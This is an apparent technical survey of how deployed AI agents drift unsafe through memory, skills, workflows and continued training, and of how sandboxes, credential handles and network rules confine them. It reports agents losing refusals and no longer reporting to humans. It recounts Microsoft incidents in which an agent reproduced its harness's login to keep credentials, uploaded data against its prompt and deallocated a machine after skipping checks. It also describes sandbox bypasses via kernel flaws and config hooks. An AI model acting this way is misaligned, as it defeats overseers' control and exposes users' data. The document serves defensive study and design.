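Many agents save notes on past work to do better next time. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this affects safety when the weights stay the same. They gave SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of ordinary software repairs, from which it distilled strategies. They then asked it for harmful code, both with an empty memory and with the strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

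The refusal rate fell by 45 points but harmful success rose by only 20, so many of the answers that replaced refusals were not successful attacks. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports a more extreme case, in which a harness cut explicit refusals from 46.0% to 8.7% while the attack success rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Refusal counts alone can therefore exaggerate the danger. The SE-Agent comparison also does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of having more text in the context.

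Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The refusal rate rose to 66.9% and the harmful success rate fell to 13.1%, but the instruction restored less than half of the lost refusals.

An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memory. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed whatever had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the memory. The cases were designed to tempt the models, so the figure measures susceptibility and is only weak evidence of how often real histories would mislead them.

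A longer simulation ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. The agent behaved stably until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten queries give only a coarse measurement, but the refund is recorded in the logs, and a test at round 50 would have given no warning of the collapse.

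### Separating memory from changing work

An agent may make more mistakes in its sixth month than in its first because its memory has become worse or because its work has become harder. Al-Tawaha and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

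They solved this by using the same 40 test requests throughout. They built a memory from the first ℓ interactions, froze a copy, and gave the agent the requests without letting it save anything. They repeated this every 200 interactions. A violation counted as caused by memory only if the agent behaved safely on the same request with no memory, and if the unsafe content could be traced to something it had retrieved. None of the stored interactions came from an attacker.

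On two synthetic workloads, a medical practice and a university registry, the rate of such violations rose to 0.3–0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed at about 0.1–0.2 for a design that favours recent items. In a typical failure, the assistant answered one patient's question with details from another patient's record. Designs that summarize also did worse, because a summary can merge facts from separate conversations into a claim that neither supports. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not remove the upward trend, which suggests that the main cause is the amount of stored material.

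These rates overstate everyday risk because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

They also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that keep their memory in plain text files and have access to the user's files and credentials, by planting unique strings in place of real credentials and searching for them in the output, the written files and the tool log. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes increased violations in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Haiku 4.5 the steepest. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 test tasks, of which these rates represent two and six. No agent flagged the exposure in any run.

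A harness can catch some of this before the model answers. One monitor compared the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved notes, and it found 97% of violations in the medical data and 98% in the registry data. Its other scores imply that about half its warnings were false alarms, which may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its memory.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to detect drift that doesn't show up as a leak or a missing refusal. The method matches each tool call to the corresponding call from a run without memory, then counts the settings that are strictly worse with memory.

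### Drift through skills and workflows

A learned skill is a procedure or small program that an agent saves for reuse. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models a harmless task that encouraged them to write a tool, followed by a similar task where security mattered. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the saved tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

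The arrangement of model calls can drift too. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the workflow that scored best on coding problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and then selected the best answer. The refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

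An attestation of the weights would have remained valid throughout these experiments. To notice the changes, an operator would also need to record versions of the memory, skills and workflow, and retest the agent when any of them change.

### Agents that keep training

Some agents also update their weights. Shao and colleagues examined models that generate their own practice problems and train on the solutions, and found that every model's safety scores fell. In the two models they followed over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. This decline can happen even when the practice data contains nothing harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

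A common safeguard is to penalize the new policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before the training. The training process then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π_new(y | h)/π_ref(y | h)) over responses y drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference considered unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

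Suppose the reference policy refuses 99% of one class of dangerous request and the new policy refuses 90%, so that it complies ten times as often. If nothing else about the responses changes, the divergence on that class is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 ≈ 0.14 nats.

If the class makes up one request in a thousand and behaviour on the rest stays the same, the average over all traffic is about 0.00014 nats. A change of style can raise the average far more. If the model goes from opening 50% of its answers with a greeting to opening 60% that way, that adds 0.02 nats, about 140 times as much. Even if the model stopped refusing the dangerous class altogether, that would add only 0.0046 nats.

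An operator who watches the average divergence would therefore miss the loss of refusals. The penalty is less affected by the rarity of requests that call for refusal than the average is, because rarity reduces the reward for changing behaviour on those requests as much as it reduces the penalty. Rarity becomes a problem when refusals fall as a side effect of learning something useful on ordinary requests, because the gain across all the traffic then far outweighs the penalty for the lost refusals. If requests that call for refusal never appear in the training traffic, the penalty doesn't reflect the loss at all. An operator could detect the loss by measuring divergence separately on each class of request that matters, provided that someone has thought of the class.

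The penalty also does not capture the effects of memory, because it compares two sets of weights on the same context. SE-Agent's weights never changed, so the divergence was zero even though its refusal rate fell by 45 points.

### What a passed test establishes

Behavioural regression testing means running a fixed set of test situations again after every change to the weights, prompt, memory or tools. It works well when the tests target the behaviour of interest. For example, an operator could send the agent 100 requests from the dangerous class and raise an alarm if it fails to refuse four or more. This test would detect a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 90% more than 99% of the time, and would give a false alarm about 2% of the time if the rate had stayed at 99%. An operator sampling random traffic would need about 100,000 requests to get 100 from that class.

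An agent can pass every trial in a test and still fail later. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, that probability is 5% when p is about 0.001. Observing no failures in 3,000 trials therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 such tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the operator would need about three million trials without a failure.

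The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to see whether agents stayed within what their users had authorised. When an agent overstepped at least once on a task, it did so in about 83–86% of that task's runs on average. Running 750 tasks four times each gives 3,000 results, but if the repeats nearly always agree, the evidence is close to that of 750 independent trials, and the bound is about 0.4%.

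The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. An agent tested with an empty memory has passed only for ℓ = 0, and the work of Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggests that this result will be too optimistic after months of use. Random sampling also doesn't represent an attacker who searches for the one input on which the agent fails.

### Refusal and reporting in Avalon-M1

A test can also measure the wrong behaviour. Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as an organisation in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and learn from the group's combined reward. The training description includes no penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

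The researchers tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of training, in three scenarios with 30 runs per version. In the takeover scenario, the agents could revoke a human committee's control or raise concerns with an independent inspector. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report and whether to tell the regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, agents faced pressure from other agents to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service, and could alert the team running the evaluation.

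| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent revoked human control in 300 runs | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 on |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 on |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

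Refusal stayed almost universal throughout, but reporting to humans declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell and then recovered, with no statistically significant change between steps 50 and 200. Every version would have passed a regression test that scored only refusal.

For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem. Between 88% and 98% of agents in the takeover scenario considered the override in their reasoning, and until step 180 at least 97% of cyberattack runs contained an agent that considered alerting the evaluators. By step 200 that share of cyberattack runs had fallen to 70%. The model playing the hostile agents changed at step 186, which makes the last three cyberattack results less comparable with the rest, but reporting had almost disappeared before then.

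The evidence that reporting declined is stronger than the evidence that harmful action was absent. Reporting fell from every run to at most 7% of runs, a drop far too large to be chance with 30 runs per version. There were no takeovers in 300 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1% per run on the average rate across the ten versions. For the final version alone, with 30 runs, the upper bound is about 10%. Counting the 2,400 agents individually would not lower these bounds much, because the eight agents in each run read one another's messages.

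Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. They did not test this explanation. They also had no comparison model trained alone on the same tasks, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. They plan to try rewarding agents for external reporting.

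## How a sandbox confines the code an agent runs

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do, whatever weights, memory or instructions led the agent to choose them. Tests and digests can reveal that an agent has changed, but they don't stop it from running a harmful command.

Suppose the coding agent has edited the source code and now runs the test to check the repair. The harness starts a program that loads the agent's new code and any libraries it depends on, and this program may start others. A harness that checks only the agent's request would find an ordinary test command.

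*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends enforcing limits in the operating system because a harness cannot observe or restrict what another program does after handing control to it. Operating system rules apply to every process in the sandbox, however the process started.

### The layers beneath one command

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes change what the kernel makes available to the program or which system calls the kernel will carry out.

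Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own version of a resource the kernel manages. The test command might get a process list that contains only itself and its children, and a network with no outside connection. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. Containers rely mainly on these two features.

A system-call filter, usually seccomp on Linux, checks each system call before the kernel acts on it. It can forbid a whole type of call, but it checks only the call's number and numeric arguments, not the file's name, so it can't distinguish a request to open the source code from one to open the permissions file. Landlock, another Linux feature, can make this distinction because it restricts access by folder. Before the command starts, its process gives up access to everything except a list of folders. Every program the command starts inherits the restriction,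 and none of them can undo it.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the command and the host's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program in Go, a language that prevents common memory errors. As gVisor's introduction to its security explains, it handles the command's system calls and page faults itself and makes only limited calls to the host kernel. A separate process, which gVisor (2019) calls the Gofer, handles most of the disk access.

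A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts its own full kernel for the command. The test's system calls go to that kernel, and the processor's virtualization features keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, manages the microVM's access to the real hardware.

WebAssembly instead limits the instructions a program can contain. A WebAssembly program can compute with its own memory and call functions that the surrounding runtime supplies, but it has no instruction for a system call. If the runtime supplies no function for writing files, the program can't write files. The coding agent's test could not run this way without changes, because compilers and test tools usually need a full operating system.

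| Layer | What it intercepts or restricts | What remains shared with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and control groups | The processes, folders and networks the command can reach; its memory and processor time | The kernel | The harness needs permission to create namespaces |
| System-call filter | Types of system call | The kernel code behind every permitted call | Programs that need a blocked call fail |
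| Landlock | File access, by location | The kernel and the file system | Someone must list every folder the command needs |
| gVisor | All system calls and page faults | The host kernel, through a limited set of calls | Slower system calls; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM | All system calls, in a separate kernel | The hypervisor, the hardware and any folder the host shares | Start-up time and memory for a second kernel |
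| WebAssembly | Every call that leaves the program | The runtime and the functions it supplies | Tools must be compiled for it |

The right sandbox depends partly on who uses the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a gVisor container for code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and a lighter operating-system sandbox for Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. Anthropic gave Cowork, a desktop assistant for people who may be unable to judge a shell command, a full virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, since the agent can act inside it largely without asking. The virtual machine also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on their employees' computers, which Anthropic had not foreseen.

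### What a shared kernel puts at risk

Namespaces, system-call filters and Landlock all depend on one kernel working correctly. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tests what happens when it doesn't. The company ran three copies of the same coding agent: one in a virtual machine, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside a virtual machine. OpenShell is an NVIDIA sandbox that combines Landlock, a system-call filter and a network proxy.

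The test used a flaw, in the Linux kernel since 2017, that let a program alter the in-memory copy of a file it was only allowed to read. Containers built from the same image share that copy. With OpenShell alone, the test program changed the in-memory copy of a marker file while every protection was active, and the change appeared in another container on the same machine. The file on disk stayed the same, so checking only the disk would have missed the change. In both setups with a virtual machine, the program changed nothing.

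In a simpler attack, a command sent the agent's environment variables, which often contain secret keys, to another machine. The virtual machine did not stop this, but OpenShell's proxy blocked the traffic. Only the combined setup stopped both attacks.

The evidence for the virtual machine is limited, because Red Hat sells the product and the test included only two attacks. The kernel attack also failed before it had altered anything inside the virtual machine, because the machine's method of sharing files doesn't expose the host's in-memory copies. The test therefore doesn't show how well the hypervisor would contain an attacker who had taken over the virtual machine's kernel. The finding about OpenShell is firmer, since one successful attack is enough to show that a protection can fail. Red Hat adds that a similar attack might alter the sandbox's own enforcement program, which runs on the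 same kernel. Updating the kernel removes this flaw, and using a separate kernel limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

### A specification in four lines

A sandbox is easier to check when its limits are written down. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents that work through shell commands and gave a formal specification of the sandbox that runs them. For a process P, which includes all of its descendants, the specification requires

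writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ L
net(P) = ∅
wall(P) ≤ T

where W is the task's working folder, L is a fixed list of system folders, and T is a time limit. Landlock enforces the limits on reading and writing, and a separate network namespace removes outside connections. A watchdog process stops the command when its time runs out, which was after 10 seconds in Su and Wen's experiments.

If W is the coding agent's workspace, the write limit lets the test command change anything in W, including the source code, the test and the permissions file, but not the harness's installation or the developer's other projects. The command could delete everything in W without violating the specification. Su and Wen added a filter that rejects commands containing certain destructive patterns, but a filter on a command's text can't check what a program does after it starts.

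The read limit stops the command from reading private keys in the developer's home folder, but not the access token, which is in W. Without network access, the command can't send the token elsewhere or use it to publish anything. But the sandbox returns the command's printed output to the harness, which puts it into the model's context, so a command that prints the token exposes it to the model. The command could also copy the token into the source code, which the developer may later publish. In Lampson's terms, the output and the repaired code are legitimate channels, and a network rule doesn't block them.

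Cutting off the network has an ordinary cost as well, because a repair that needs a missing library will fail until someone installs it.

The time limit stops a test that never finishes, but the specification sets no limit on memory or disk space. A Linux control group could cap the memory. The specification also requires stopping the test and "all of its descendants", but the watchdog stops only the processes in the session it started. A process can move itself into a new session and keep running. Stopping the whole control group would meet the requirement more closely.

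### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

The harness reads the permissions file and usually runs outside the sandbox. If the test command adds a line to that file, the sandbox allows it because the write is within W. The next time the harness loads the file, it may allow commands that it would previously have refused. A confined program can therefore change the behaviour of an unconfined one without leaving the sandbox.

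Some configuration files can cause code to run, as well as change permissions. A hook is a shell command that the harness runs when a certain event occurs, such as the user submitting a prompt. A skill may include scripts. A settings file may list commands that the harness runs to start local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. NVIDIA warns that hooks and the start-up commands of MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can write to these files can therefore have a command run with the developer's full authority. If the files belong to a shared code repository, the change can affect everyone who downloads the repository.

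NVIDIA lists three mandatory controls: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. A user may approve some writes outside the workspace, but configuration files may be changed only by the user's own manual edit. The rule for configuration files is stricter because people who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore rarely stopped an action, though this doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

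If C is the set of protected configuration files, the write limit becomes

writes(P) ⊆ W \ C

so the command may write anywhere in the workspace except to those files. Su and Wen's Landlock rules can't express this limit as they stand. They consist only of grants, and the grant on W covers everything beneath it. An operator could instead move the protected files out of W, mount them read-only, or grant write access only to subfolders that contain none of them.

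An agent that can delete files in a folder may be able to replace a read-only file with a new one, so protecting the contents of existing files is not enough. C must also cover files that don't exist yet, because a harness may look for an optional settings file that the agent could create. Anthropic notes that a sandbox has to resolve a link before checking its path, because otherwise a link in an approved folder can lead to a file outside it.

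The sandbox's own settings need the same protection. A proposal from the software company GitLab, *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, describes a directory that held both the sandbox's settings file and the agent's scratch files, a workaround used because the sandbox did not let the agent write to the usual temporary folder. It proposed letting the agent write to the temporary folder and moving the settings to a place where the agent could not write. That location caused errors on machines without administrator rights, so developers moved the settings again, to a folder that any user can normally write to, according to GitLab's *Move SANDBOX_SYSTEM_DIR to /var/tmp for non-root image compatibility*. Because that folder's ordinary permissions don't protect the settings, they now depend on the sandbox's explicit ban on writing there.

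A protected file can still be dangerous if its contents were hostile from the start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In one, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at start-up, so a hook in them could run before the trust prompt appeared. The fix was to read the settings only after the user had agreed. In GitLab, a repository's configuration file can contain a setup script. GitLab's *Security considerations* warns that this script runs outside the sandbox with the credentials of whoever starts the job, even if someone else wrote it.

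Making configuration files read-only doesn't protect against every file that can later take effect outside the sandbox. The agent must be able to write to the source code it repairs, and the developer will eventually run that code, perhaps without a sandbox. Only reviewing the code or testing it again in a sandbox can address that risk.

### Confining one tool or the whole agent

A sandbox can enclose each tool separately or the entire agent, including its harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares examples of both. IronClaw runs each tool in WebAssembly with access only to the workspace and approved web addresses. NemoClaw puts a complete copy of the OpenClaw agent in a container with its configuration built in.

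Each agent faced 16 attacks in its own virtual machine, which was reset before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attack had its intended effect. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw without a wrapper failed all 16 tests.

| Result | IronClaw (each tool confined) | NemoClaw (whole agent confined) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 16 | 7 | 11 |
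| Attacks that did not apply | 4 | 0 |
| Overwriting the agent's code | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changing the agent's configuration | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Extracting the system prompt | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Reading another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The configuration result is consistent with the two designs. IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, and Pirch and colleagues point out that any such gap leaves the protection incomplete. NemoClaw's container covers every route the agent has. However, Pirch and colleagues attribute both agents' failures on the sandboxing tests to minor mistakes, so one result for each agent doesn't prove that either design protects configuration better.

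The totals are also a poor basis for ranking the two designs. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, and several of the others involved problems that a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't address. For example, when two people use the same assistant, both sets of messages are inside the same container, which protects the host from the agent but doesn't protect one user's data from the other.

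According to Anthropic, confining the whole agent can also prevent mistaken exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can cause that process to let a command run outside. In the first version of Cowork, the entire agent ran in the virtual machine, and nothing outside it had the authority to make exceptions.

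Anthropic gave up that arrangement because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine but kept running code inside it, so that Claude could still respond and help diagnose the fault. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach. That is plausible for the code itself, but the main loop, which determines what code to run, is now on the host, as are local MCP servers.

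### A scale of enforcement strength

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a setting that a program may ignore to a separate virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer who writes as georgebuilds, proposes a scale from 0 to 4 for how hard a limit is to bypass. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, defines the levels more fully and dates the taxonomy to March 2026.

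| Strength | Meaning | How it might apply to the permissions file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent may edit the file |
| 1 | Cooperative: the program can ignore the limit | The system prompt forbids editing it |
| 2 | Enforced by software that the program can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure | A service outside the sandbox handles every write and rejects writes to this file |
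| 3 | Enforced by the kernel and irreversible once applied | Landlock gives the command no write access to it |
| 4 | Structural: the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The file stays on the host, with no copy inside |

A harness that blocks only its own file-editing tool would not reach level 2, because the agent could make the same edit with a shell command.

The taxonomy scores seven layers separately: isolation of the computation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over individual actions, and logging. It counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, scores 4 for files, 2 for network and 1 for credentials, so it fails the test despite its strong isolation. Its credentials score is low because it keeps secrets in environment variables that the agent can read.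 Adding Warden, a tool that scores 2 for credentials, would make the combination pass, because georgebuilds gives combined products the higher score at each layer.

That rule assumes that a failure in one layer leaves the others working. Red Hat's test is a counterexample, since a single kernel flaw got past file rules that would score 3. The score describes the type of enforcement and is little evidence of whether a particular product implements it correctly. The taxonomy is also a first version awaiting community review, and according to the TechRadar article, nearly all of its product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing.

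### When the sandbox does not start

Documentation can't show whether a sandbox is running on a particular day. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agents' jobs, which it calls flows, on build machines inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow by default runs without the sandbox if the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges to create its namespaces. The job log shows a warning, but the limits on files and network don't apply, and the flow can reach any address that the machine can. This behavior, which engineers call failing open, keeps the work going, but people have little reason to read the log of a job that finished successfully.

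Administrators can now select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With this setting, a job stops with an error if the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox. A project's configuration file can't turn this requirement off.

GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own machine image or setup script. The setting checks for the runtime by looking for a command called srt, and those projects control which program has that name. Zarov and colleagues moved their file check out of the agents' sandbox for a similar reason.

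Requiring a sandbox also makes the service depend on it. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an outage in June, when a change to the default configuration prevented new projects from running flows with sandboxing on. The sandbox's network proxy did not support a connection type that the new configuration needed. Projects with custom setups were unaffected.

If a job may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting outbound traffic where the job runs, for example with a firewall on the host machine. The firewall applies whether or not the sandbox starts, but it does not restrict access to files as the sandbox does.

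## Keeping the harness, credentials and network rules out of reach

No command inside the sandbox can change a firewall on the host. The harness, the credentials and the network rules need similar protection, because an agent that can reach any of them may be able to loosen its own limits without escaping the sandbox.

### A check that shares a machine with the agent

Many harnesses run on the same machine and under the same user account as the commands they supervise. An operating system normally lets a program read and edit its user's files and stop that user's other programs. Suppose the coding agent's harness rejects any command that names the permissions file. A command that passes this check could still read the check's source code, edit it, or stop the process that runs it. Reading the code may be enough to get around the check, because it shows which commands the check would miss.

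Microsoft had this problem with Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services and can change those services. In the first design, the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code all shared one machine. Microsoft had inherited this layout from coding assistants, where a person can usually step in. It concluded that better checks on the same machine would not have helped, because an agent can inspect, modify or stop a check as easily as the check can inspect a command.

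The alternative is to run the harness in a separate trusted environment and send commands to the sandbox through a narrow interface. The agent may fully control the sandbox, but the harness has no files or processes there. The trusted computing base then includes the interface and the code that handles the sandbox's potentially hostile output. Because that output enters the model's context, prompt injection can still influence the next command.

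The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent in one virtual machine, which protected the host but left the agent's code on the same machine as the harness. The risk depends on what the harness controls. If it holds no credentials and can't change the sandbox's limits, an agent that takes it over gains little. An agent would gain far more by taking over Microsoft's harness, which fetched credentials and enforced policy.

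### Four incidents without an attacker

Microsoft rebuilt the agent after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

In an early test of a feature for proposing code changes on GitHub, the agent's short-lived access token expired. The harness was supposed to supply credentials, but the agent read the harness's source code, reproduced its login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own disk for reuse. Completing the login did not mean the researcher had decided that the agent should hold a lasting credential.

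Another time, the agent had to interpret a screenshot from an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service online and uploaded the screenshot, which the network allowed even though the agent's prompt prohibited it. The screenshot was a test image, but customer data could have left the same way.

During an investigation, the agent found a credential left in a customer's code repository. The agent copied the secret into its report and also stored it in memory, along with a warning against using it. Someone replacing the credential later would be unlikely to look for copies in either place.

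In the remaining incident, the agent deallocated a virtual machine, which means it shut the machine down and released its hardware. Its instructions required five safety checks first. When the logging service became unavailable after the third check, the agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It had valid authority to do so, and the action took a path that the approval policy didn't cover.

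Microsoft concluded from four incidents that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits. Four incidents can't establish that as a prediction, but it is a useful assumption for design. A command has the same effect whether the model invented it or an attacker planted it, so a barrier that blocks the effect works in both cases.

### What Microsoft has deployed

The redesign has four layers: a separate sandbox, protected credentials, approval of changes, and limits based on who is asking. Parts of two layers are still unfinished.

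| Control | Incident it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox separate from the harness, with no outbound traffic by default | The copied login and the uploaded screenshot | Part of the rebuilt system |
| Credential handles | The copied login | Part of the rebuilt system |
| Removal of secrets from tool output | The memorised credential | Internal pilot |
| Human approval of every change, and a ban on deletions | The deallocated machine | In production |
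| Automatic risk scoring of proposed actions | The deallocated machine | Still being built |
| Tools, memory and credentials that depend on the caller's role | None of the four | Part of the rebuilt system |

Each agent's tools and model-written code now run in a microVM, while its reasoning and orchestration stay in a trusted runtime outside the microVM. The agent can still inspect files, start processes and install packages, but it can't reach the code that mounts its tools, enforces policy or supplies credentials. If it tries to upload a screenshot again, the request won't leave the machine.

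Human approval is simple and safe, but it requires the same sign-off for restarting a test machine as for restarting a critical service. Microsoft wants a separate guard to score each proposed action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can go ahead unattended. It describes this as the least settled part of the design. For now, the agent can investigate alone but needs a person's approval before it changes anything.

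Microsoft reports no failure rates from before or after the redesign, and it has a commercial interest in presenting its product as safe. The incidents are good evidence that such failures happen, but the account can't show how much the new layers reduce them.

### How a credential handle works

Tools in the sandbox, such as Git, still need credentials to authenticate after the harness is moved out. Any real credential in the sandbox is available to everything that runs there, including downloaded libraries. Microsoft's solution lets tools in the sandbox use a credential that is kept outside it.

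Suppose the coding agent has repaired the fault and wants to publish its branch, a separate line of changes, to the company's repository.

1. The agent runs Git, which asks for a credential in the usual way. Microsoft didn't have to rewrite Git or the other tools.
2. Git receives a handle, a placeholder string that is useless on its own.
3. Git sends its request with the handle in it. The request must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic.
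4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the request is going to the approved repository, that it only publishes the approved branch, and that the handle is unused.
5. If the request passes every check, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards it.
6. The handle stops working when the request is complete, so sending it again achieves nothing.

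The real credential never enters the sandbox's files or memory, or the model's context. The destination check is necessary because a list of permitted websites would have to include GitHub, which the agent needs for its work, and a thief could send a stolen GitHub credential to another account there.

The proxy has to decrypt requests to replace the handle with the credential. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell makes this possible by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox and making the programs inside trust it. The proxy can therefore read most of what the agent sends, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

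OpenShell limits each placeholder to approved hosts, ports and paths. Microsoft's handles are also limited to one tool call and one use, so a program that copies a handle can't use it for later requests to the same destination.

A handle protects the credential but doesn't ensure that the agent uses it well, since the agent can still publish faulty code to the right branch. A permitted command can also return a secret as data, for example when the agent asks a cloud service for a database's connection details. Microsoft's pilot removes secrets from tool output before it reaches the model, but it can remove only those it recognises. NVIDIA acknowledges a similar weakness in NemoClaw, its software for running agents inside OpenShell. NemoClaw's pattern-based scanners miss encoded secrets.

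### What a permitted destination adds

Su and Wen's sandbox allowed no network access, which they wrote as net(P) = ∅. Most agents need some, so operators usually start from default-deny, which blocks every connection unless a rule permits it. The requirement becomes net(P) ⊆ D, where D is the set of permitted destinations.

Even a short D can let the agent do a lot, because each destination is a service that acts on the agent's requests. If F(s) is everything service s will do for the agent, then what the agent can do through the network is the union of F(s) over every s in D. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists what the agent gains from several presets, which are ready-made sets of network rules. The Slack preset lets the agent post in any channel its token can access, and the GitHub preset lets it change repositories and issues. The preset for PyPI, the main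 public library of Python packages, blocks publishing but lets the agent install any package, including a malicious one.

An operator can reduce F(s) by limiting which requests the agent may send and which programs may send them. In NemoClaw's GitHub preset, only the Git program can connect to GitHub. OpenShell uses the kernel to identify the connecting program and records a digest of that program on first use. If the program later changes, the proxy blocks the connection. A script therefore can't connect to GitHub directly, but the agent can still run Git.

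These limits depend on how the operator configures them. For destinations with rules on individual requests, OpenShell by default logs violations but still forwards the traffic, so that operators can test their rules first. Until the operator switches to enforcement, these rules don't block any requests. Approvals also accumulate, because when the agent requests an unlisted destination and the operator agrees, OpenShell adds it to the sandbox's policy, where it stays until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox.

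NemoClaw denies outbound traffic by default, but its standard setup selects the Balanced tier, which includes presets that allow traffic to four package and model services. The preset for npm, the JavaScript registry, relays traffic without inspecting individual requests, because some versions of the npm client don't work with inspection. The default denial covers only unlisted destinations, so an operator still has to read the list to know what is allowed.

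### Authority that can only narrow

The controls so far treat the agent as having one user. Azure SRE Agent serves whole teams, whose members have different privileges. Microsoft therefore requires that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it:

authority(session) ⊆ authority(caller) ∩ limits(environment).

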